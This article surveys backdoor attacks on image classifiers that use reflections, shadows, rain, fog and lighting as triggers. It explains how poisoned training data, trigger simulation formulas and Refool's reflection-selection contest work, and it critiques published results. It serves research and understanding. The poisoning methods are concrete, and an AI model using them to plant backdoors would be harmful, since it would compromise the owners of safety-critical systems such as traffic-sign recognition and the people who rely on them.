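# Reflections, Shadows and Weather Effects as Image Backdoor Triggers

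## What a backdoor trigger is and why attackers turned to natural effects

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns to do this from a training set of pictures, each labelled with the correct class. Anyone who can tamper with the training set can teach the classifier an extra rule without its owner's knowledge. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a certain cue, called the trigger. The first triggers were things that didn't belong in the picture, such as a coloured square. Later researchers tried natural-phenomenon triggers, which look like ordinary optical or weather effects: a reflection in a window, a cast shadow, rain, fog or a change of light.

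### A backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a neural network that finds and classifies American road signs. They started with 8,612 images of stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To poison a stop-sign image, they digitally pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit". Speed limit was the target class, the label an attacker wants the model to give when the trigger, here the yellow square, is present. They then trained the network on the altered and unaltered images together.

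Nothing about the training itself has to be unusual. Training adjusts the network's internal weights until its total error over the training set is as small as it can make it. With poisoned pictures in the set, that total is

Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x̃), t)

where L measures how far the network's answer f is from the label. The first sum runs over clean pictures x with their true labels y, and the second over poisoned pictures x̃ with the target label t. The procedure cannot tell the two sums apart. It can make both small by keeping the usual rules for signs and adding one more for yellow squares. When Gu and colleagues looked inside their sign classifiers, they found groups of neurons in a late layer that fired only when the trigger was there.

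On clean test images, the poisoned network scored 89.3% on average, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. With the yellow square on the sign, it classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Pasted pictures of a bomb and a flower worked slightly better as triggers, at 94.2% and 93.7%. In all these tests, software added the trigger after the camera had taken the picture. Accuracy fell more on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, than on clean images overall. It dropped from 88.3% to 82.9% with the square and to 76.3% with the bomb, so a buyer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

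The attacker in *BadNets* trains the model on someone else's behalf, or uploads a finished model for others to download, and so controls every step. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) also describes a weaker attacker who can only slip pictures into the training data, for instance by posting them online where a data collector will pick them up. How the pictures look matters a good deal to this attacker, because someone else handles them before training starts.

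### How researchers measure a backdoor

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. Guo and colleagues exclude images from the target class when they compute this rate, because even a model without a backdoor should assign those images to that class. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define the rate without that exclusion. On a test set with ten equally large classes, their definition would give a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor a success rate of 10%.

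A trigger can also lower the accuracy of a model nobody has tampered with. On composites, the yellow square alone lowered the average accuracy of Gu and colleagues' clean network from 90.0% to 82.0%. An effect that covers the whole frame could easily lower it further. *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020), the paper that proposed reflections as triggers, reproduces a photograph in which a real reflection led an ordinary classifier to label a black bear as a chair with 82% confidence. So a high error rate under fog or glare is weak evidence of a backdoor. If there is a backdoor, the errors should fall in the target class far more often than a clean model's errors do on the same images.

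The poisoning rate is the share of training images the attacker has altered. Over the whole set it is P / (P + B), where P is the number of poisoned images and B is the number of clean ones. The same fraction within a single class is the class poisoning rate. Papers report one or the other, and the two can differ widely. Liu and colleagues altered a fifth of the target class in each of their datasets, or 3.16% of all images in a 13-class set of German traffic signs and 0.57% in a 60-person set of faces.

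Poisoning attacks also differ in whether they change the labels. Dirty-label poisoning alters images of other classes and relabels them as the target class, as with the stop sign labelled "speed limit". Clean-label poisoning alters images of the target class and keeps their labels. The attacker would paste yellow squares on correctly labelled speed-limit signs and hope that the model learns to associate the square with that class. In both attacks, the attacker puts a yellow square on a stop sign at test time.

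Poisoned images with clean labels are more likely to pass inspection, but a model trained on them is much less likely to learn the trigger. A network can recognise a speed-limit sign with a square on it by the features it uses for any other speed-limit sign, and ignore the square. Guo and colleagues describe how early attackers struggled with this problem. A 2018 attack changed one pixel in every training image of the target class, and the resulting model could no longer recognise that class when the pixel was missing. A 2019 successor kept clean accuracy nearly intact, but it had to lay a ramp or wave pattern over a large share of the target class, 20% or 30% of its images.

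### Backdoors and test-time attacks

Many papers about shadows and raindrops study test-time attacks, not backdoors. In a test-time attack, an attacker changes an input to fool a normally trained model without tampering with the training data. The changed input is called an adversarial example.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, attacked traffic-sign classifiers with shadows. Their program darkens a triangle on an image of the sign, checks the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and moves the triangle until the predicted label changes. With shadows of average darkness, this took roughly 90 to 130 queries per image. When the shadows were added digitally, the classifiers mislabeled 98.23% of images in an American test set and 90.47% in a German one. When real shadows were cast on physical signs filmed by a moving camera, the attack succeeded more than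 95% of the time.

These figures are also called success rates, but they count any wrong answer, whereas a backdoor's attack success rate counts only predictions of the target class. The two are therefore not directly comparable. Zhong and colleagues found it difficult to push the classifier towards a particular label because an attacker can vary so little about a shadow.

The raindrop papers follow the same pattern. *AdvRain* (2023) describes a search for the positions where drops on a camera lens most reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (2023), the researchers sprayed water on a sheet of glass, filmed through it, and kept any video frame that misled a normally trained network with no backdoor.

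A test-time attacker takes the model as given and searches for a shadow or a pattern of drops that exploits an existing weakness, whereas a backdoor attacker picks the cue first and then trains the weakness into the model. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a benign program. They expect backdoors to survive any fix for those bugs, because networks are meant to detect properties of inputs and treat inputs with those properties differently. A shadow's success against ordinary models is therefore weak evidence of how well shadows would work as triggers. A trigger also need not affect a clean model, so the attacker can choose something inconspicuous.

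### From coloured squares to reflections

The first attackers chose simple triggers. Besides their road-sign backdoor, Gu and colleagues trained one on handwritten digits, using a bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the corner as the trigger. These triggers are fixed patches that look the same in every poisoned image, and a person looking through the training images would see them.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, wanted triggers that were harder to notice and that an attacker could carry in front of a camera. They attacked a face-recognition model trained on around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. To hide the trigger, they blended it into the whole photograph, so that each pixel became α times the pattern plus (1 − α) times the original. With a random noise pattern at α = 0.2, which is hard to see, 115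 poisoned training images were enough to plant the backdoor. When they raised α to 0.5 in the test images, the model identified 97.43% of them as the target person.

For the portable version, Chen and colleagues used software to add a pair of glasses to the faces. About 57 such images, or roughly one in ten thousand training images, gave a success rate of around 90%, again on composites. But the average person in the set had fewer than 500 images, so 57 additions would make up about a tenth of an average person's class. Earlier researchers had made adversarial glasses for test-time attacks, but each wearer needed a specially designed pair, whereas a backdoor works with a shop-bought pair that different people can wear.

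All of this was still dirty-label poisoning, with one person's face labelled as another person in the training set. Liu and colleagues argued in 2020 that simple filtering or human inspection of the data would expose such attacks, because the labels are wrong and the trigger patterns look out of place. The clean-label attacks then available fixed only the labels. A model can ignore a weak trigger on a correctly labelled image, so these attacks needed strong triggers, which left visible stripes or noise, especially at high resolution.

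Some researchers responded by making the trigger invisible. Guo and colleagues describe triggers built from tiny computed perturbations, the least significant bits of pixel values, or slight warping of the image. The computed perturbations work only on digital files, so an attacker who has to act in front of a camera can't use them. Other researchers used visible triggers with an innocent explanation. In 2019 Bhalerao and colleagues used a regular rise and fall in the brightness of video frames, and a year later Liu and colleagues combined clean labels with reflections like those that may appear in any photograph taken through glass. A reflection can change many pixels, which a clean-label attack needs, and an inspector who sees it can dismiss it as ordinary.

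An attacker who uses a natural effect as the trigger loses some control over when the backdoor activates. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner holding their bright pixel was dark in every clean digit, so that the backdoor could not go off by accident. Chen and colleagues tested their models with other glasses, and none of them worked as the trigger. Attackers have no such assurance with fog or window glare, which occur naturally in photographs. If any reflection could set off the backdoor, the model would misbehave in ordinary use and its owner might well find out.

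### Four grades of test

Adding a reflection to an image file is much less work than arranging one in front of a camera, but a backdoor that responds to the added reflection may not respond to a real one. Tests therefore differ in how much of the effect is real. In the table, a "trigger image" is the material that software adds to a photograph, such as the scene that seems to be reflected in the glass. A "photographed trigger" was physically present in the scene or on the lens when the camera took the picture.

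| Grade | Poisoned training images | Test images with the trigger | What a success establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Composites | Composites using the same trigger images | The model learned these trigger images, perhaps by heart |
| 2 | Composites | Composites using trigger images it has never seen | The model learned the simulated effect more generally |
| 3 | Composites | Photographed triggers | The simulation is close enough to the real effect to stand in for it |
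| 4 | Photographed triggers | Photographed triggers | A model can learn the real effect as a trigger |

The composite results for the yellow square belong to grade 1. So do the main results of Liu and colleagues, who drew their test reflections from the same selected pool they had used for poisoning. Gu and colleagues also ran one grade 3 test, in which they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that the attack can carry over from composites to photographs, but one photograph is not enough to estimate how often it does.

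The grades run from less real to more real, but difficulty does not follow the same order. Grade 3 may well be the hardest for an attacker, since the model has to recognise a real trigger after training only on simulated ones. Chen and colleagues encountered this problem when they photographed five friends wearing real glasses from five angles. For the faintly blended version of the attack, edited images were not enough, and they had to add real photographs to the poisoned data, which puts the experiment between grades 3 and 4. They always tested on a person whose face was absent from the poisoned images. With sunglasses and 40 poisoned images, half of them photographs, the model mistook two of the five people for the target in every picture. For the other three, the attack still failed on some pictures with 200 poisoned images. Reading glasses were harder, and 80 poisoned images ensured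 only that the attack would work on at least one of each person's five photographs.

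## How reflections, shadows, rain, fog and light are simulated

A yellow square is easy to add to an image because it covers the pixels beneath it. Reflections, fog and the other natural effects mix with the scene, so the software needs a formula for combining them, which researchers call an image-formation model. A network trained on the resulting images learns whatever the formula produces, including any errors.

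Almost all of these formulas have the same problem, because the pixel values in image files are not proportional to amounts of light. A camera's sensor readings are proportional to the light that reaches it, but the camera converts them into pixel values along a curve that reserves more of the range for dark tones. This conversion is called gamma encoding. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (the brightest white the file can hold), the stored value is roughly the amount of light raised to the power 1/2.2. A pixel stored as 0.60 therefore received only 0.60^2.2, or about 0.33, of the light that makes full white. When light from two sources falls on the same pixel, the amounts of light add up, but the stored value is not the sum of the values each source would produce alone.

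### Reflections

A camera pointed at a window receives light from the scene behind the glass, plus some light that the glass reflects. Liu and colleagues simulate this with

x_adv = x + x_R ⊗ k

Here x is the clean photograph, x_R is a second photograph that supplies the reflected scene, and x_adv is the composite. The symbol ⊗ stands for convolution, which replaces each pixel of x_R with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. The kernel k is the small grid of weights used in that sum. The second photographs were ordinary pictures from a public collection, so no real reflections had to be photographed.

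The kernel k depends on whether the reflection is in focus. If the reflected scene and the objects behind the glass are both in focus, k is a single number α, which Liu and colleagues draw at random between 0.05 and 0.4, and the reflection appears as a sharp, faint second image. If the reflection is out of focus, k is a Gaussian blur that gives a pixel at distance r from the centre the weight exp(−r²/(2σ)²), with σ between 1 and 5. As printed, these weights add up to about 12.6 even at σ = 1, so anyone using the formula has to scale them down or the reflection will overwhelm the rest of the image.

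Thick glass produces a ghost, a second copy of the reflection beside the first. The kernel then has two spikes, and the composite at pixel position p is

x_adv(p) = x(p) + α₁·x_R(p) + α₂·x_R(p − δ)

where δ is the shift between the copies, from 3 to 8 pixels, and the intensities lie between 0.15 and 0.35. The optics of a window pane support the use of two copies. A surface between air and glass typically reflects about 4% of the light, according to Wu, He and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal*. The front of the pane therefore returns 0.04 of the light. Light that enters the glass, reflects off the back and leaves again comes to 0.96 × 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.037, so the second copy is nearly as bright as the first. The next path has three reflections inside the glass and returns less than a ten-thousandth of the light. Nobody would see it unless it came from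 something like a lamp or the sun.

The larger error lies in the plus sign. Suppose a background pixel has the stored value 0.60, the reflected scene has 0.80 at the same place, and the intensity is 0.2. Adding stored values gives 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.76. To add light instead, the software first undoes the gamma encoding, which turns 0.60 into 0.325 and 0.80 into 0.612. It then computes 0.325 + 0.2 × 0.612 = 0.447 and encodes the sum again, which gives 0.69. The gap depends on the background:

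| Stored background value | Result of adding stored values | Result of adding light |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 1.06, cut off at 1.00 | 0.96 |

Adding stored values brightens every pixel by 0.16, up to the maximum value. Adding light instead raises the dark pixel by 0.29 and the bright one by only 0.06, which is why people see themselves in a shop window mainly where the shop is dark. A composite made from stored values therefore shows too much of the reflection over bright areas and too little over dark ones.

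Researchers who build reflection-removal software have known about this problem for some time, because they need realistic training images. *A Categorized Reflection Removal Dataset with Diverse Real-world Scenes* (2021) recovers the background by subtracting a photograph of the reflection from a photograph of the mixed image. This worked on raw sensor data but left visible residues on ordinary colour images. Someone who starts from downloaded pictures has no raw data and does not know each camera's exact curve. Wu and colleagues therefore undo the gamma with an exponent drawn at random between 1.8 and 2.2. The exponent makes little difference in the example above, where 1.8 gives 0.70 and 2.2 gives 0.69.

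Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Reflection Separation via Nonlinear Superposition and Feature Interaction*, tested several formulas against real photographs. They used triplets from an existing dataset, each with a photograph of a scene through glass (I), the background alone (T) and the reflection alone (R). They cut these into small patches and scored how well each formula predicted I from T and R, using the coefficient of determination (R²), which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. The plain sum T + R scored −0.693. Giving each layer a free weight, aT + bR, raised the score to 0.978. A version that undoes and reapplies a gamma of 2.2 scored 0.970, and one with an extra term for the product of T and R scored 0.987.

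The plain sum is so inaccurate because the camera's encoding makes a faint reflection much brighter. In the worked example, the reflection photographed alone would be stored as 0.38. Adding that to 0.60 gives 0.98, but the true value is 0.69. Most of the improvement in these tests comes from the weights, and correcting for gamma adds nothing further. But Hu and colleagues fitted new weights for every patch, and brightness varies so little within a small patch that suitable weights can approximate the gamma curve there. One pair of weights for a whole photograph would fit less well. The formula of Liu and colleagues weights the reflection but fixes the background's weight at 1.

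A background weight of 1 also means that all the background light passes through the glass. By the 4% rule, a clear pane passes about 92% of the light that hits it head-on, which would lower the example pixel from 0.69 to 0.68. Tinted glass blocks more light and changes its colour. *CLEAR* (2026), a paper on reflection removal, lists this loss of light among the defects of the plain sum. It uses I = T + R + Φ instead, where Φ is a correction that a network estimates for each image. The correction covers effects such as saturation, in which bright areas reach the highest value the file can store and lose their detail.

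Saturation also makes bright lights in the reflected scene too dim. A lamp in an ordinary photograph is stored as 1.0 even if it sent the camera fifty times as much light as white paper. A real pane that reflected 8% of the lamp's light would add four times the light of full white, which would turn that part of the picture pure white. The simulation adds at most α, so the lamp looks like a dim grey disc.

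The most thorough simulations now trace the paths of light through a virtual pane. An early example, *Single Image Reflection Removal with Physically-Based Training Images* (2019), wrapped ordinary photographs around three-dimensional shapes and rendered them with a glass model that produces ghosts, blur and loss of light, but the lamps in those photographs were too dim. Guo, Lao and colleagues (2026) solved this in *SIRR-LMM* by using panoramas that record the true brightness of light sources. They also varied the thickness, tint and roughness of the glass, added double glazing, and applied a standard gamma curve, white balance and compression to the rendered images. However, *Dereflection Any Image with Diffusion Priors and Diversified Data* (2025) states that synthetic reflections, including physically rendered ones, often fail to close the gap to real data.

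### Fog

Droplets between the camera and an object scatter some of the object's light away and scatter daylight towards the camera. The usual formula for both effects, Koschmieder's law, applies to each pixel:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

J is the pixel in clear weather and I is the same pixel in fog. A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that gets through the fog. It depends on d, the distance to the object in metres, and on β, the density of the fog per metre. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 5%, which is about 3/β.

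Suppose a dark object with J = 0.3 is in fog with A = 0.9 and β = 0.02, which gives a visibility of 150 metres. At 10 metres, t is 0.82 and I = 0.3 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.41, so the object still looks dark. At 100 metres, t is 0.14 and I is 0.82, so the object has almost vanished into the fog. A uniform grey overlay gives the object the same value at both distances, which looks more like a dirty window. A network trained on such overlays would learn a loss of contrast across the whole frame, without the increase with distance that fog produces.

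The fog formula needs a distance for every pixel, which an ordinary photograph does not contain. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) compared two programs that supply these distances. The first fills the gaps between laser measurements, and the second estimates distance from the photograph alone. On objects within 120 metres, the first program's typical error was 1.9 metres, half the second program's. But it placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away. At β = 0.02, about 40% of the light from a sky at that distance would get through the fog, leaving clear blue sky above a foggy road. Mohamed and Huang chose the second program, which put the sky kilometres away. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) had exact distances because it took its scenes from a driving simulator, but this means its clear images are computer graphics, not photographs.

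Many programs also tint the fog blue because they take the atmospheric light, A, from the sky in the clear photograph. Real fog is close to neutral grey because its droplets are large enough to scatter all colours about equally. Mohamed and Huang checked this on more than 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog from two collections. The red, green and blue values of A averaged 0.64 each in one collection and 0.85, 0.85 and 0.88 in the other. Their software sets the three values equal and keeps them roughly within this range. In 440 paired comparisons, people preferred its simulated images to those of an established simulation method 93% of the time.

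Researchers also add different amounts of fog. *Foggy Cityscapes*, a widely used set of street photographs with computed fog, has three densities, with visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. The fog in *FogDrive* is much thicker at each level, with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. A result for "fog" can therefore refer to a light haze or to fog in which a driver could barely see the car ahead.

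The basic form of the law treats fog as equally dense everywhere, though real fog drifts in patches. Some programs vary the density with random noise. Others compute how light scatters several times as it passes through the fog, which takes much more memory and time. A single value of A also cannot produce the glow around a street lamp. This matters for night scenes, which make up half of those in *FogDrive*.

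The gamma problem also affects fog. Koschmieder's law describes light, and Panwar and colleagues define J as light, but Mohamed and Huang define it as the clear input image. Applying the formula directly to stored values makes nearby fog too thin. In the example above, it gives the object at 10 metres a stored value of 0.41 instead of the correct 0.48. At 100 metres the difference is small, with 0.82 instead of 0.85.

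### Shadows

Simulating a shadow means darkening part of the image. Zhong and colleagues, whose test-time attack used triangular shadows, convert the image to the LAB colour system, in which L is lightness, A runs from green to red and B runs from blue to yellow. Inside the triangle they multiply L by a factor k and leave A and B unchanged. To choose k, they compared shaded and sunlit areas in 400 photographs of real shadows. The mean ratio of shaded to sunlit lightness was 0.43, though it varied widely with the light, the surface and the camera. Lightness follows human perception, so the light itself falls by much more than L does. A surface whose lightness drops from 70 to 30 sends the camera only about 15% as much light as before.

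A more physical formula starts from the light that falls on the surface. In each colour channel,

I = ρ·(v·E_sun + E_sky)

where I is the light reaching the camera, ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects, E_sun and E_sky are the light arriving from the sun and the sky, and v is the visible fraction of the sun's disc. In full sun v is 1, and deep in a shadow it is 0.

A shadow darkens gradually across its edge, because the object blocks only part of the sun's disc there. The sun appears about half a degree wide, so the soft edge is roughly a hundredth as wide as the distance from the object to the surface. A branch 5 metres from a road sign casts a shadow with an edge about 5 centimetres wide. In the formula of Zhong and colleagues, the lightness drops from 70 to 30 between neighbouring pixels. An edge this sharp suits a piece of card held close to the sign but not a branch or a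 distant building. An attacker could soften it by darkening the pixels gradually across the border.

The second term explains the colour of shadows. A shaded surface outdoors gets most of its light from the sky, so shadows under a clear sky are bluish. Zhong and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. The mean ratio between shaded and sunlit areas was 0.99 for the A channel but 0.90 for the blue–yellow channel. They treated both channels as unchanged, so their simulated shadows are probably a little too warm. The flat triangle also doesn't follow the shape of whatever it falls on. A real shadow bends where a surface bends and jumps where one object stands in front of another.

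### Rain

Rain in the air and rain on the lens look quite different. A drop falling at 8 metres per second moves 8 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, so the camera records a bright streak. Software usually imitates this by adding a layer to the picture:

I = J + N ⊗ K

J is the dry scene, N is a field of random bright specks, and K is a kernel that smears each speck in the direction the rain falls. *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (2020), a paper on test-time attacks, simulates rain with the same components and a set of translation parameters. When the researchers used the settings to guide a real-world version, they found that the simulated and real-world images were "not very similar" in appearance and suggested better rain-making equipment.

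Simulating rain with only a layer of streaks omits most of its effects on a scene. Distant rain blurs into a haze that, like fog, thickens with distance. Rain also darkens roads, makes them reflect headlights, and dulls the light. Streaks added to a photograph of a sunny street with dry asphalt may reveal that the image is a composite.

A drop on the lens or windscreen works as a tiny lens of its own. It bends light from a wide part of the scene into a small spot, usually upside down, and the camera blurs the spot because it is focused farther away. A reasonable formula is

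I = (1 − m)·J + m·D(J)

where m runs from 0 outside the drop to 1 at its centre and D(J) is the bent and blurred view through it. The important part is that D depends on J. The same drop looks green in front of a tree and grey in front of a road.

The simplest simulations drop this dependence. In *fakeWeather*, Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues (2022) attacked classifiers at test time with images only 32 pixels wide. They added the same pattern of small crosses, pairs and lines to every image, always in the same pale grey. This pattern is more like the coloured square of the early backdoors than water on glass, so we would learn very little about rain if it worked as a trigger.

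The effect also depends on where the drops are placed. In *AdvRain*, one random arrangement of drops lowered a classifier's accuracy by 3%, while drops in carefully chosen positions lowered it by 60%. Both arrangements were simulated, although the paper calls the random one natural rain.

*Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* uses a network that learns the appearance of drops from photographs instead of a formula. The training data were 1,119 pairs of real photographs, with and without drops on the glass. One network learned to add drops to a clean picture while a second learned to tell the results from real photographs, and each improved by competing with the other. The first network receives the background as input, so its drops can depend on the scene. The statistical distance between the generated images and a set of real ones was 34.0, compared with 33.3 between two sets of real photographs.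 These values are very close, but all the images came from the collection used to train the network, so the result may not hold for other cameras or other kinds of glass.

### Lighting

A change of light affects the whole frame, and software can imitate it with three adjustments:

I_c = f(e·g_c·L_c)

The index c stands for the red, green or blue channel, and L_c is the amount of light in that channel after the software has undone the gamma encoding. The exposure e multiplies all three channels. The gains g_c set the colour temperature; a higher red gain and a lower blue gain give a warm evening light. The tone curve f turns light back into stored values, and the simplest such curve is gamma encoding.

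For example, doubling the exposure of a neutral grey pixel with a stored value of 0.60 raises that value to 0.82, whereas doubling the stored value directly would exceed the maximum. Applying a red gain of 1.2 and a blue gain of 0.8 to the original pixel turns it light orange-brown, with red, green and blue values of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.54. Changing the tone curve's exponent from 1/2.2 to 1/1.8 darkens the original pixel to 0.54 but leaves pure black and pure white unchanged.

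These adjustments change the amount and colour of the light but not its direction. Tinting a midday photograph orange does not add the long shadows of a low evening sun or make one side of a face brighter than the other. Software also cannot restore detail that the camera did not record, so lowering the exposure of an overexposed sky turns it flat grey without bringing back the clouds. In a real camera, automatic exposure and white balance compensate for dim or orange light, so an attacker who dims the lights in a room may change the stored image much less than the simulation suggests.

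A strong light in or near the frame adds lens flare, which appears as streaks, discs and haze. It forms when light scatters on dust or bounces between the lens's glass elements. Wu and colleagues simulate it as I_F = I_0 + F + noise, where I_0 is a clean photograph and F contains only the flare. They add the two as amounts of light rather than as stored pixel values. They computed half of their flare layers for lenses with simulated dust and scratches. For the other half, they photographed a bright lamp in a dark room at a thousand angles and used software to generate the angles in between. Even the images with photographed flare are composites, because the lamp never shone on the scene in the clean photograph.

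## Experiments with simulated reflections

Liu and colleagues proposed Refool, a clean-label reflection attack, in 2020. Classifiers trained on its poisoned images assigned most test images with a reflection to the target class. Software generated every reflection, both in training and at test time, so the results apply only to composite images.

### Choosing the reflections

The reflected pictures came from PASCAL VOC, a public collection of everyday photographs. Liu and colleagues took 5,000 at random and narrowed them down to 200. They reasoned that some pictures would make poor triggers, because a small reflection is hard to plant and a strong one is easy for a person to notice. To sort them, they ran a contest on the 13-class set of German traffic signs. Each round had four steps:

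1. They picked 200 candidates, at random in the first round and by score after that.
2. They added each candidate to one training picture as a sharp, blurred or doubled reflection.
3. They trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network with 34 layers, on the poisoned set.
4. They added each candidate to validation pictures from the other classes and counted how many the network assigned to the target class.

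That count is the candidate's score. For reflection i it is

W_i = the number of validation pictures x for which f(x + x_R,i ⊗ k) = t

where f is the network from that round, x_R,i is the reflected picture, k is a randomly drawn kernel and t is the target class. The validation set held 100 pictures from each of the 12 other classes, so scores could run from 0 to 1,200. A reflection that sent 700 of those pictures to the target class would score 700.

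Liu and colleagues gave the 4,800 candidates not tested in a round the median score, so that some would be tested in the next. This works if the median comes from that round's 200 scores, because roughly the better half of the tested reflections then stays and untested ones fill the remaining places. But the printed algorithm takes the median over all 5,000 scores, most of which are still at their starting value of 1. The median would then stay at 1, and the first random 200 would keep nearly all their places. The algorithm also draws the pictures to poison from the entire training set, although the attack only makes sense if they come from the target class, as the paper's own definition requires. Anyone rebuilding the method from the printed version would have to correct both points.

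Even with the corrections, the search covers only part of the pool of 5,000 candidate reflections. Liu and colleagues ran 14 rounds, which would try at most about 1,500 candidates at roughly 100 new reflections a round. They found effective reflections within nine rounds.

The score depends only on success, with no penalty for reflections that people would notice, so the selection may well favour bright pictures with strong contrast. Each reflection is also tested only on a network that has just trained on it, so a high score could mean that the reflection resembles many of the others, or just that it is easy to memorise.

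An attacker has to select the reflection pictures only once. Liu and colleagues reused the 200 selected pictures, unchanged, against Belgian and Chinese traffic signs, faces of public figures and everyday objects. Reuse is possible because the attacker puts the reflections into each new training set and each new network learns them afresh, so the pictures only have to be easy to learn. Large shapes and enough contrast to show up over any background probably make them so, and these properties have little to do with the German road signs used for the selection.

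It is less clear how much the contest helped. The first round on the German sign dataset used 200 random reflections, which provides a comparison, but Liu and colleagues did not test a random set on the other four datasets. Random reflections might have worked nearly as well there.

### Results on five datasets

In each dataset, the target class was the first on the list. Liu and colleagues picked a fifth of that class's training pictures at random and added a random one of the 200 reflections to each. They trained the network for 200 passes over the data, then added random reflections from the same 200 reflections to the test pictures. The paper gives poisoning rates as percentages of the whole training set, so the counts below are those rates multiplied by the size of each set.

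| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy, honest model | Clean accuracy, poisoned model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs (GTSRB) | 13 | 4,772 | 151 (3.16%) | 87.40% | 86.30% | 91.67% |
| Belgian signs (BelgiumTSC) | 11 | 3,556 | 82 (2.31%) | 99.89% | 99.51% | 85.70% |
| Chinese signs (CTSRD) | 22 | 2,028 | 18 (0.91%) | 97.11% | 95.01% | 91.70% |
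| Faces (PubFig) | 60 | 5,181 | 30 (0.57%) | 91.31% | 91.12% | 81.30% |
| Objects (ImageNet subset) | 12 | 12,406 | 406 (3.27%) | 91.78% | 90.32% | 82.11% |
| Objects, with a DenseNet | 12 | 12,406 | 406 (3.27%) | 93.01% | 92.63% | 75.16% |

The first five rows use a ResNet-34. The last uses a DenseNet-121, a network with a different layout.

Eighteen poisoned pictures of Chinese signs worked as well as 151 of German ones. All the attacks poisoned one in five pictures in the target class, so the poisoned percentage of the whole set mostly depends on the size of that class and is not very informative. Someone posting pictures online and hoping that a data collector will find them would have to supply a fifth of all the examples of one particular sign, which is much harder than poisoning "less than 1% of the data" sounds.

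One of the printed rates looks odd. If 406 object pictures are a fifth of their class, the class has about 2,030 pictures, nearly twice the average for that dataset. Either the target class was unusually large or one of the figures is wrong.

Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.1 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also charted the predictions on the German signs class by class. The poisoned network classified most clean pictures correctly and put most pictures with reflections in the target class.

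The success rates are probably slightly too high, because Liu and colleagues include test pictures that already belong to the target class. The target class makes up about 16% of the German training set. If it makes up the same share of the test set, and the network classifies all of those pictures correctly, the success rate on the other classes is about 90% instead of 91.67%. The same correction lowers the rate for objects from 82% to 79%, and from 75% to 70% with the DenseNet. It hardly changes the results for Chinese signs and faces, where the target class is small.

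### What raised and lowered the success rate

Liu and colleagues varied the attack on the German signs, always with composites. The three kinds of reflection worked about equally well:

| Reflection | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 87.30% | 83.59% |
| Blurred | 90.46% | 85.00% |
| Doubled (ghost) | 90.33% | 85.63% |
| Random mixture of all three | 91.67% | 86.30% |

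The paper does not report how much these figures vary between training runs, so the gap between blurred and doubled reflections is not evidence of a real difference, and the mixture's lead of about one point may not be either. Sharp reflections did worst on both measures, possibly because their intensity can be as low as 0.05, while the intensity of doubled reflections starts at 0.15. About one in seven sharp reflections has an intensity below 0.1, which would leave the network little to learn from.

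Training on one kind of reflection and testing on another would have been more useful, but the published comparison does not include this experiment. A network that had learned only blurred reflections and still responded to ghosts would have learned something fairly general.

Liu and colleagues raised the share of poisoned pictures in the target class from 0 to 80% in steps of ten points. The attack's success rate climbed until about 40%, or some 300 pictures, which was twice the original poisoning rate, and then levelled off. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed.

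Liu and colleagues also tried four other German signs as the target. The attack's success rate ranged from 87.98% to 91.81%, so it does not depend heavily on which sign is the target. Clean accuracy varied more. It fell to 81.75% with one of these targets and to 81.29% with another, about six points below the model without a backdoor. They state that accuracy drops by less than three points in all their tests, but this holds only for the targets in the main results. A six-point drop might make a careful owner suspicious.

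On the same object pictures, success was seven points lower with the DenseNet than with the ResNet-34. The winning reflections may suit the ResNet-34 because the contest used one, or DenseNets may be somewhat harder to poison this way. A single comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

### The comparison with older attacks

Liu and colleagues compared Refool with three earlier backdoor attacks, again on composites. Refool had the highest success rate on every dataset. Its largest lead was over BadNets, which uses a small fixed pattern, here black and white squares in a corner. BadNets had a success rate of 24.12% on the German signs and 11.40% on the Belgian ones.

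These are strange numbers for an attack that usually works very well. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FRBAT*, a study of triggers in fluorescent ink, also ran BadNets on German signs as a comparison, and their success rates averaged 90.65%. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| Setting | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of the whole set | 3.16% | 5% |
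| Labels of the poisoned images | Unclear | Changed to the target class |
| Networks | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 and three others |
| Training | 200 passes | 30 passes |
| Accuracy of an honest model | 87.40% | 95.22% to 97.25% |
| BadNets success rate | 24.12% | 87.82% to 93.82% |

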